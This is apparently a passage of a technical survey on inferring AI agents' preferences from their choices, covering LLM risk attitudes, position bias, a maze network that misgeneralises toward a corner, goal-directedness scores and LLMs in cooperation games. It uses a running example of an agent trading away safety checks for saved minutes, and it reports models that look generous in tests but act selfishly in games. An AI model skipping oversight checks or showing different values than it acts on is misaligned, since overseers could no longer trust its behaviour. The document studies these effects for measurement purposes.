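| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. The lowest, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be partly due to chance. The researchers estimated each of its probabilities from a limited number of answers, so sampling error can easily reverse close comparisons.

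Independence scores were much lower, ranging from 0.122 to 0.920. This test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others and measures how far the log-odds between the original two move. The score is 2 / (1 + exp(size of the shift)), so 1 means no shift. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of 3, and Gemma 4's 0.122 means a factor of about 15. Adding an inferior option mostly affects forecasts for close decisions, because a threefold change in the odds moves a 50% probability to 25% or 75%, but a 99% probability only to 97% or 99.7%.

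The independence score also depends on how strongly a model's choices respond to expected return. The scale κ measures this as the rise in log-odds for each extra percentage point of return, so dividing the shift by κ converts it to units of return. Gemma 4 has the worst score, but by this rough calculation its shift is worth about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best score. The original score is the relevant one for forecasting probabilities, but the shift in units of return is more useful for judging how much a longer menu distorts an exchange rate.

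When both portfolios were identical, most models almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But in further tests on the open-weight models, they also found that position matters when the options differ. They counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders of a menu, and so chose a different portfolio each time. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of menus with a trade-off between the two and in 42% of menus where the fitted utilities were equal. Position therefore affects close decisions most, and an exchange rate depends on those decisions.

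### Measuring and changing a model's attitude to risk

To measure the trade-off itself, the researchers fitted one utility function to each model:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the model's aversion to risk. All twelve estimates of β were positive, and the largest was nearly four times the smallest. Suppose a model holds a portfolio with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 20%, and we offer one with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 8B would be indifferent if the new portfolio returned 9.6%. Ministral 3 8B would need 15.8%.

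That difference depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Listing the same numbers in a compact format cut Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which lowers its required return to about 10.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, taking it from one of the most cautious models to almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings tested. So a β measured with one prompt is a reasonable forecast for other prompts with some models and nearly worthless with others, and finding out which requires testing a second wording.

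Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each training menu, they calculated the utilities under a target β, multiplied the difference between them by a chosen κ, and adjusted the model until its log-odds were close to the result. With β targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates on new menus were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These miss the targets by several standard errors, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

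Training on the utility differences alone didn't make the models consistent in other ways. Their independence scores were 0.355 for the low target and 0.587 for the high one. These rose to 0.948 and 0.800 after the researchers added penalties for favouring a label and for changing the odds when an inferior option appeared. The high-target model still had cycles in 5 of 120 triples. Developers can therefore train a model to follow a known utility function quite closely, at least on the type of menu used in training. Researchers can then check their estimation methods against that known function.

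### What happens when the model reasons first

All these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues also had to switch reasoning off, because their method only works if the first token is the answer. When a model reasons first, the probabilities of its final answer are still exactly a softmax of the logits, but those logits depend on the reasoning it has just written.

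Suppose a model's reasoning favours portfolio A in 60 of 100 runs and B in the other 40. The reasoning almost settles the answer before the model writes the letter, so the log-odds of A at that point might be +10 in one run and −10 in the next. The model's overall preference is to pick A 60% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.4, and neither single-run number measures it. To estimate it, a researcher has to sample many complete answers and count the choices, as with a model whose logits are hidden.

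In a small follow-up, Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The models generally responded more strongly to differences in value. The estimated β fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The effect of position grew in all four models, even relative to their stronger response to value, and it reversed direction for Qwen. For Llama, the first option's advantage rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. Reasoning evidently doesn't remove position bias in small models like these, and a risk attitude measured from immediate answers is a poor estimate of the risk attitude of an agent that reasons before choosing.

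### Held-out choices and calibration

A model can fail one of these tests and still predict well. Forecasts should be judged on held-out choices from menus that are not in the fitting data. If answers to the same menu appear in both the fitting data and the test data, a model can do well by reproducing the answers it was fitted to.

Chawla and colleagues avoided this by holding out every answer to a fifth of their pairs at a time. They compared a softmax with one value per item to a mixture of up to five softmaxes, each with its own values and its own rate of random picks. The mixture predicted as well or better in most cases. Its advantage was largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

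The components of such a mixture do not necessarily represent different values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver as the third largest of the 50, while the heaviest component ranked it 41st. This disagreement seems to reflect confusion about Denver rather than two different outlooks. The mixture also has no term for wording or order, so some components may reflect those. This matters little for predicting answers to the same mix of prompts, but a great deal for predicting what the agent will do in one session.

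We need to check the predicted probabilities as well as how often we predict the agent's favourite option. If we get only the temperature wrong, we still predict the right favourite in every two-option menu, but our probabilities are off. To check calibration, we group the forecasts by size and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the agent chose the option being forecast. In a group of 100 independent choices with forecasts around 70%, chance often produces a difference of 5 percentage points but rarely one of 15.

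A temperature that is well calibrated for easy decisions may be wrong for hard ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents' moves in grid worlds with the best possible moves. The agents' moves differed more from the best ones in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles. A temperature fitted in small grids would therefore give overconfident forecasts in large ones, even though the agent had the same goal in both.

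A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore what the agent is being offered, for example by predicting the agent's average skip rate for every offer. A better overall measure is the average logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the option the agent chose, which rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and specific.

### A mouse between the cheese and the corner

The agents so far have answered questions, but *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studies one that acts. It is a small neural network, with 3.5 million parameters, that Langosco and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and the mouse reached it in nearly every episode. When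 the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. In others the two routes split at a fork, called the decision square. A first analysis used four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Its predictions were right in 83.3% of mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would reach it. Unexpectedly, the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when one of the four distances, from the fork to the corner, was larger.

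Peli, one of the researchers, then did a more careful analysis. Of 10,000 new mazes, 5,239 had a decision square, and in these an observer who always made the same guess would be right 71.4% of the time. Peli tried eleven ways of measuring distance, using logistic regression, which is the two-option softmax with the distances as attributes. Six of them predicted better than the baseline individually. When Peli put these six into one regression, some of them changed sign, which often happens when attributes are closely related. Three kept the same sign throughout:

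- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they correctly predicted whether it got the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. The unexpected effect from the first analysis did not hold up.

The effect of straight-line distance on the mouse's choices is surprising. Suppose the mouse assigns fixed values to reaching the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by the number of steps it takes to get there. If the two are worth the same and the discount factor is 0.95 per step, cheese 10 steps away is worth 0.60 of its full value and a corner 20 steps away is worth 0.36. The mouse has to walk around walls, so straight-line distance doesn't affect these values. Two mazes with the same step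 counts should lead to the same choice probabilities, even if the cheese is just behind a wall in one and far across the maze in the other.

The evidence is stronger for the straight-line distance from cheese to corner than for the one from fork to cheese. Leaving out the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. The number of steps from fork to cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so each can largely substitute for the other, and leaving out either one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese did not lower accuracy. Peli is confident about the number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner, but only weakly believes in the straight-line distance from fork to cheese.

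How often the mouse reaches the cheese is also an imperfect measure of its preference. The mouse moves partly at random, so a longer route gives it more chances to wander off, and it could reach distant cheese less often without preferring it less. To check this, the researchers edited mazes by hand and measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Adding steps to the route without changing the straight-line distances reliably lowered that probability. They had less success making similar edits to test the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

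The researchers think that the mouse may be better described as having several context-dependent drives, which they call shards. One pulls it towards cheese and another towards the corner, and each has more influence in situations like those where training rewarded it. This would explain why cheese near the corner is more attractive, since that's where the mouse found it in training. They are tentative about this. A statistician told them that no simple rigorous method suited their data. Because they looked at only one decision per maze, they also couldn't distinguish an agent with a stable but strange utility function from one whose priorities change as it moves.

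They also suggest a utility function that might account for the two strong effects. In it, the mouse gets some value on every turn for being near the top-right corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, and discounts the future. The mouse also doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the game, so cheese near the corner is attractive because it expects to keep getting value from the corner afterwards. They doubt that this function would predict well in detail but say it deserves a fair test.

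That test would be more informative than the regression. The regression is evidence against one simple utility function, but the researchers didn't fit any discounted utility model to the same mazes and compare its predictions. Distances predict the mouse's choices fairly well, and step counts alone probably aren't enough, but until somebody makes that comparison, we can't rule out that a compact utility function would do as well as the distances.

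A commenter on Peli's analysis objected that the network might be too weak for us to draw conclusions from it about more capable agents. The commenter expected an agent trained with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of its environment, to act much more like a pure cheese-seeker, and offered an even bet that it would get the cheese in over 90% of the test mazes. The reply was that the mouse already solved its training task almost perfectly, as did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Agents trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region still sometimes went to the corner. More varied training seems likely to weaken the pull of the corner, and both sides thought that scattering the cheese across the maze would help. But how a better-trained mouse would behave doesn't affect predictions about this one.

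### How much a utility function explains

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a given utility function accounts for an agent's behaviour. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. Take the utility function, build the softmax-type policy that follows from it, and choose the temperature at which this policy best predicts the agent's actions. The score is

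average of [ln(probability the policy gives to the agent's action) − ln(1 / number of available actions)]

with the bracket summed over all the decisions in an episode. This is the logarithmic measure from the calibration test, minus what random guessing would achieve.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting softmax also gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

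Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged because the temperature is free. The score is zero for a utility that the agent's actions can't affect. The temperature can be negative, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. The score measures how informative the utility function is about the agent's behaviour, whether the agent seeks high or low utility.

A correct utility function can get a low score when the agent's choices are nearly random. Suppose the checking agent faces equal numbers of 8-minute and 15-minute offers for skipping one check. Its true utility function scores only 0.02 per decision at temperature 1, but 0.49 at temperature 0.1. A wrong function can score almost as high. If we assume that a check is worth 12 minutes instead of the true 10, the score at temperature 0.1 is still 0.43. The difference between 0.49 and 0.43 is the useful number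 for choosing between the two exchange rates.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions and take the highest score. To keep the twitching robot from getting the maximum score, they let utility depend only on chosen features of the world, such as the agent's location, and not on its actions.

They tried both versions in a 4 × 10 grid with a goal at the top right and a cliff along the top edge. The agent has to reach the goal without falling off the cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. For agents that followed the best policy, the score for the true reward function was 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. With an unknown utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the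 nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did. The inferred goal can therefore be narrower than the real one and still give better predictions, at least until something blocks the nearest squares.

In another experiment, the agents moved at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, the true reward function scored only 2.4, while the search over utility functions reached 26.1. This is probably because the agents moved at random even at the edge of the cliff. A softmax without a lapse term can allow for such low-utility moves only by raising the temperature everywhere, which worsens its predictions of the other 90%. A low score can therefore come from a wrong choice rule even when the utility function is right.

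The search uses a neural network and may miss the best function. With the one-square goal, for instance, it averaged 34.3, while the true reward function scored 37.8. The score also depends on which situations the agent visits. Two nearly identical agents can score very differently if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on how the researcher defines goals and agents. This is a fair objection to ranking different agents by a single score. It is a weaker objection to comparing two utility functions on the same agent's choices, because the definitions are the same for both and we can judge them by which predicts the choices better.

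*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. In one task, the agent has to measure blocks and build a tower from them. An agent that measures badly will build a worse tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. In a softmax fitted to the same agent's choices, the measuring errors would appear as a higher temperature or a weaker preference for tall towers.

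## Separating preferences from decision errors over many steps

An agent that measures blocks badly makes one kind of error. A task with several steps allows more kinds, and most of them can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose an agent gives nothing in a game where it and a partner each receive 10 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.6 tokens to the player who gave it and 0.8 to the other player, so giving makes the pair richer and the giver poorer.

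An agent that contributes nothing may be selfish. It may also plan badly. If its partner copies its contribution in the next round, giving 10 tokens costs 4 now and earns 8 later, which an agent that considers only the current round misses. It may also be repeating its last choice out of habit, or the choice may have been a slip. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A selfish agent gives to a copying partner in every round but the last if it plans well, and never gives if it doesn't look ahead. A habitual agent's choice depends on its previous one, and slips are equally common whatever the stakes.

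A researcher who assumes perfect choice has to attribute every choice, including mistakes, to the agent's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows that adding softmax noise helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. In one of its examples, a person ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows for temptation, in which a reward counts for more when it is close, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The 0.59 probability is not decisive, but it rises if we assume in advance that very noisy choice is unlikely.

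Errors can also look like kindness. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most people in shared-fund experiments seemed confused about the payoffs, even when they played with computers, and attributes most of their apparent altruism to this confusion. Wang and colleagues later argued that only 2.5–4% of players misunderstand the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players in one of Wang's studies got a comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz.

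Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone can't settle such disputes, so a researcher has to assume something about which errors are possible. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their Preference-Behavior Model fits a utility function together with five parameters that describe how the agent turns utility into choices.

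### Utility and planning

The utility function covers the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and an environmental outcome that neither player earns money from.

utility = [M × ((1 − A) × own payoff + A × partner's payoff) − G × payoff gap + N × environmental outcome] / 10

M is the weight on money, and A, the altruism parameter, is the share of that weight placed on the partner's payoff. G is the weight on inequality and is negative for an agent that likes a large gap. N is the weight on the environment. M, N and the absolute value of G must add up to 1, which fixes their scale. One environmental unit is worth N / M tokens.

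The following decision uses invented numbers. The agent has M = 0.75, A = 0.2, G = 0.15 and N = 0.1, and each token in the fund adds 0.2 environmental units. The game lasts three rounds. The partner gave 5 tokens in the first round and then copies the agent's previous contribution. The agent gave nothing in the first round, so it leads 14 tokens to 8 and the partner will give nothing in the second. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent can give either 0 or 10 tokens.

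| Effect of giving 10 instead of 0 in round two | In round two | In round three |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −4 | +8 |
| Partner's payoff | +8 | −4 |
| Size of the payoff gap | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental outcome | +2 | +2 |
| Utility | −0.10 | +0.44 |

For round two, the utility is [0.75 × (0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 8) + 0.1 × 2] / 10 = −0.10. The last column assumes that the agent gives nothing in round three, which is its best choice because the partner has no later round in which to repay it. The gap is 6 tokens on every path because giving only changes who is ahead. A researcher therefore learns nothing about G from this decision alone and needs other scenarios to estimate it.

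The action value combines the two columns:

action value = expected [utility change this round + δ × value of the best action next round]

With a discount factor δ of 0.75, giving 10 is worth −0.10 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.23 more than giving nothing. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists often treat the discount factor as known. Abels and colleagues estimate it instead. In the formula, the agent expects to choose perfectly in later rounds, even though the rest of the model predicts that it won't.

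Discounting makes the agent care less about later rounds in every decision. An agent might instead look ahead in some decisions and not at all in others, so the model also includes a one-step planner that considers only the current round. For this planner, giving 10 is worth 0.10 less than giving nothing. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that such a planner's losses can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, one action has the higher immediate score but leads to no later reward, while the other leads to a reward one step later. A planner that chooses by immediate score never gets that reward, however large it is, but looking a single step ahead is enough to get it.

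### From action values to a choice

The model first applies a softmax to each planner's action values. With a precision of 10, the agent's log-odds of giving are 2.3 when it plans ahead and −1.0 when it doesn't, so it gives 91% and 27% of the time, respectively.

A positive repetition bias b raises the log-odds of the agent's last action. Our agent gave nothing last time, so b = 1 lowers the log-odds of giving to 1.3 and −2.0, and the probabilities to 79% and 12%. A negative b describes an agent that tends to switch.

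The last two parameters are ω, the share of decisions in which the agent uses the one-step planner, and ε, the lapse rate. The complete rule is

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action if planning ahead) + ω × P(action if one-step)] + ε / (number of actions)

With ω = 0.2, the probability of giving is 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 12% = 65%. With ε = 0.1, it becomes 0.9 × 65% + 5%, or about 64%. The agent gives nothing in the other 36% of cases, although giving is clearly in its interest.

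Now suppose a researcher sees the 64% and fits a simpler model. With a model that never looks ahead, and has the same precision and no habit or lapses, the researcher can explain why the agent so often accepts an immediate loss by raising A from 0.2 to 0.37. But this mistakes the agent's interest in being repaid for altruism. Suppose the model instead has perfect foresight and no discounting. Over the two rounds, giving earns 4 tokens for the agent, 4 for the partner and 4 environmental units, so no positive weights on these three can explain a refusal. If precision stays at 10, the only way to fit the 64% is to raise G to 0.86, and the researcher would conclude that the agent cares about little except equality.

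Other decisions can rule out these mistakes. In the last round, planning makes no difference, and the original agent gives only 16% of the time after giving nothing in round two. The falsely altruistic agent would still give 64% of the time.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

Abels and colleagues use Bayesian inference. For each combination of parameters, they calculate the probability of every choice the agent made, multiply these probabilities, and weight the result by how plausible the combination was before seeing the data. A sampling algorithm then draws combinations in proportion to these weights. If an altruistic short planner and a selfish long planner fit the data equally well, both appear among the draws, and the interval for altruism is wide. Fixing the planning parameters first would make this interval misleadingly narrow.

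The prior favours good decisions, with means of about 0.8 for the discount factor and about 0.2 each for the one-step share and the lapse rate. It treats all preference weights as equally plausible. The fit therefore attributes behaviour to decision errors only when the choices support that explanation, though with little data the result will depend on the prior.

A mixture of two planners describes limited foresight only crudely. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead infer both an agent's goals and how long it runs a step-by-step planning algorithm before acting. They used this method to infer people's destinations from their routes and speakers' meanings from their words, and to predict human chess moves. The method did at least as well as softmax noise in all three tasks, and the inferred planning time correlated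 with chess players' skill. It requires a planning algorithm that gives usable answers when stopped early, whereas the two-planner mixture requires only one extra number.

### Three dilemmas and 24 sets of instructions

Abels and colleagues tested their model on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. The Public Goods Game is the shared fund from the example, except that players can give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 10. In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the Common-Pool Resource Dilemma, players draw on a shared stock. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort grows, and the stock collapses if they take too much.

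Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. The partner was a script, and the prompt gave its exact rule, such as always giving 3 or copying the last contribution. The researchers varied the scenarios so that different preferences would favour different actions. In some public goods scenarios, for example, contributions harm the environment, so an agent that cares about the partner and one that cares about the environment should do opposite things. Each language model played 400 of the scenarios once and the other 100 ten times, which helps to show how random its choices are.

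The researchers wrote 24 preference profiles in plain language. They told the model to care only about its own material outcome in one profile, to balance other people's wellbeing with the environment in another, and to prefer the largest possible gap between the players in a third. They also specified the weights they intended for 23 of the profiles. In the remaining one, they told the model not to care about any of the four outcomes. A control condition had no instructions about preferences. Three models, three games and 25 conditions made 225 separate fits.

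Under the same instructions, the same models also answered 15 elicitation tests, most adapted from experiments on people. In these tests, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or chooses between tokens for itself and tokens for an environmental cause. These are one-off decisions, so fitting them required only the four preference weights, precision and lapses.

### Kind in the tests, selfish in the games

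In the control condition, the two sets of fits gave different estimates of altruism. In the elicitation tests, all three models split the weight on money about equally between themselves and the other person. In every game, the altruism weight, A, was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games, and it was close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game. The inequality weight was near zero in both the tests and the games.

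Bad planning can't explain the whole difference. The researchers used the elicitation fits to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more in that round than their elicitation fits predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the Public Goods Game, where they kept most of their tokens and left the partner with little.

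Partners did better in the other two games, but this isn't evidence of altruism, because a selfish agent would act the same way. It would contribute enough to prevent a loss, since that protects both players, and it would avoid overusing a shared stock, since that keeps its own returns up.

The result for the environment is harder to interpret than the one for altruism. In the elicitation tests, environmental tokens either went to a named kind of cause or were used to retire carbon permits, whereas the games counted abstract environmental units. The researchers scaled these units so that environmental and money outcomes covered similar ranges, but a language model could reasonably value a token for a charity more than a point on a scale. Payoffs to another person are tokens in both settings, so a difference in units can't explain the drop in altruism. But the other person changes from a passive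 recipient to a partner who also makes choices, and the experiment doesn't show whether that change matters more than having several objectives in conflict at once.

### How closely the fitted weights follow the instructions

With instructions, the fitted weights broadly matched the intended ones. The correlation, pooled over all four preference parameters, was 0.92 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.89 in the Public Goods Game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tests.

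Correlations this high are easier to reach when many of the targets are extreme, and the fits did best at the extremes. The table gives average fitted weights across the games.

| Parameter | Intended | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 |
| Inequality | −1 | −0.99 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.98 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 |
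| Money | 1 | 0.98 |

The fits barely distinguish a money weight of a third from one of a half. This may be partly because the instructions contain no numbers. A profile with a target of a half tells the model to care about money and one other objective, and a profile with a target of a third adds another. A model could follow both instructions sensibly without ending up at exactly those weights. Whatever the cause, anyone who writes such instructions for a real agent has to measure how the agent trades the objectives off, because the wording only determines which ones count.

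The environmental weight also varied by game. When agents were instructed to care only about the environment, the weight averaged 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.88 in the Public Goods Game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. In the common-pool game, protecting the stock is often also profitable, so it may be harder to tell from an agent's choices which of the two it is pursuing.

### Predicting choices in new scenarios

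To test prediction, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, keeping all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. They compared the joint fit with four alternatives:

- instructed preferences and practically perfect choice;
- instructed preferences, with all the error parameters fitted;
- instructed preferences and perfect planning, with only precision fitted;
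- fitted preferences and practically perfect choice.

The joint fit generally predicted better than all four versions. Beating the two that assume almost perfect choice means little when predictions are scored by the probability they give to the observed choice. Those two use a precision of 10,000, at which a mistake that loses a selfish agent a tenth of a token has log-odds of −100, so a single such mistake ruins their score.

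The second alternative resembles a method from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that learns how somebody plans from tasks in which their goal is already known. The joint fit predicted better than this alternative on all six measures in every game, though its advantage was smaller than over practically perfect choice. So the fitted weights contain information about the agent's behaviour that the intended weights lack. This could be because the language model didn't follow its instructions exactly, or because the researchers' numbers didn't exactly match the wording of those instructions.

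None of the four alternatives is the model most researchers would try first, which is an ordinary softmax with fitted preferences, fitted precision and full planning. So we can't tell from these comparisons how much the discount factor, the habit term, the one-step planner and the lapses add to that model.

### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues also took all the parameters fitted in one game, recalculated the action values under the rules of another, and predicted choices there without refitting. They compared these predictions with nearly perfect choice under the instructed preferences.

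The transferred fits predicted the agent's choice at least as often as the benchmark in most cases, and more often in every transfer to the Collective-Risk Dilemma. Accuracy was slightly lower only for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the Public Goods Game. The transferred fits were also better at predicting how choices were distributed over the eleven possible contributions. They were less reliable at predicting the overall consequences of those choices, such as each player's earnings. Every transfer from the common-pool game to the Public Goods Game did worse than the benchmark on that measure.

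The Collective-Risk Dilemma was the best source for predicting the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures. The researchers suggest that this is because giving in it is costly, as in the Public Goods Game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game. Someone who can run only one test therefore has a reason to choose a task that resembles several of the situations the agent will face.

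Preference weights from one game predicted the weights in another about as well as the instructions did, and better than the elicitation tests for money and the environment. An observer who has watched an agent play one game can therefore make reasonable forecasts in a related one without knowing the agent's instructions. However, all three games have the same four outcomes and the same kind of partner, so this is transfer between fairly similar games.

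### What the joint fit takes for granted

The researchers could calculate action values only because everybody knew the partner's rule. With an unknown partner, the agent's choice also depends on what it expects the partner to do, and a false expectation can look like a preference. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. People usually contribute less as a game goes on, but the language-model agents in that study didn't, because they failed to revise their beliefs about the other players. If an agent keeps giving to a partner who never gives back because it still expects to be repaid, fitting a model that assumes correct beliefs will make it look altruistic.

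Researchers can estimate an agent's beliefs if they know its preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used their choice of serves to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. A researcher could try the same with a learned agent, for example by first measuring its preferences with disclosed partners, then holding those estimates fixed when analyzing its play against unknown ones. This would work only if the preferences stayed the same.

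Each game had only one description and each profile only one wording, so the fits may not hold under different wording. In the portfolio experiments, risk attitudes sometimes changed severalfold when only the format of the numbers changed. The fits also assume a utility function that is linear in tokens and treats being ahead and being behind as equally bad, so an agent that minds only being behind would not fit. However, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about the true behaviour, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of how the agent chooses.

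The error parameters may also not measure what their labels suggest. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* discusses people who learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. They tend to repeat their choices, which looks like habit but comes from how they learn. The opposite confusion is possible in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which fitted a softmax learner to language models that choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The fitted precision was at the top of the permitted range, but the model had only a learning rate and a precision, with no term for habit, so some of that apparent precision could be repetition.

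Evidence from inside the network might help separate these explanations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. They estimated its beliefs from its activations, and its preferences by fitting a softmax to its moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned, even though the beliefs they could read from its activations had become less definite. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

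Someone who fitted only the moves could easily have attributed those collisions to a false belief or an odd preference. But the estimated losses depend on the fitted preferences, which predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent failure to act on preferences may therefore be error in estimating those preferences.

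## How exploration changes the trade-offs an agent shows

Most training algorithms deliberately make an agent take some actions that don't look best at the time, because the agent can't learn an action's value without trying it. This is called exploration, and while it continues, the agent makes some trades that go against its own values. Exploration can also change the values the agent learns, and that effect may remain after exploration stops.

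### Which mistakes each rule makes

Epsilon-greedy and the softmax, used so far to describe an agent's choices, are also two standard ways to make an agent explore. Suppose the checking agent can run all its checks, skip one and save 8 minutes, or skip five and save nothing.

| Action | Value | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks | 0 | 93.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% |
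| Skip one, save 8 minutes | −0.2 | 3.3% | 44.9% | 11.9% |
| Skip five, save nothing | −5 | 3.3% | 0.37% | almost never |

As *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, the softmax explores mainly among promising actions, while epsilon-greedy explores terrible actions just as often as promising ones. Neither rule depends on how often the agent has already tried an action, which matters when the agent explores to learn.

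Two agents can lose the same amount on average and still make different mistakes. At temperature 1, the softmax agent loses 0.108 per decision, mostly by skipping one check. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.062 loses as much, but it skips five checks with no gain in 2.1% of its decisions, nearly six times as often as the softmax agent does.

### A rare mistake over 1,000 steps

Suppose there are only two actions, the best one and a harmful one worth 5 less. At temperature 1, the softmax agent takes the harmful action with probability p = exp(−5) / (1 + exp(−5)), or 0.67%. If it faces this choice n times and chooses independently each time, it takes the harmful action at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

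| Harmful actions on the menu | Temperature | Chance of a harmful action per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.45% | 99% |

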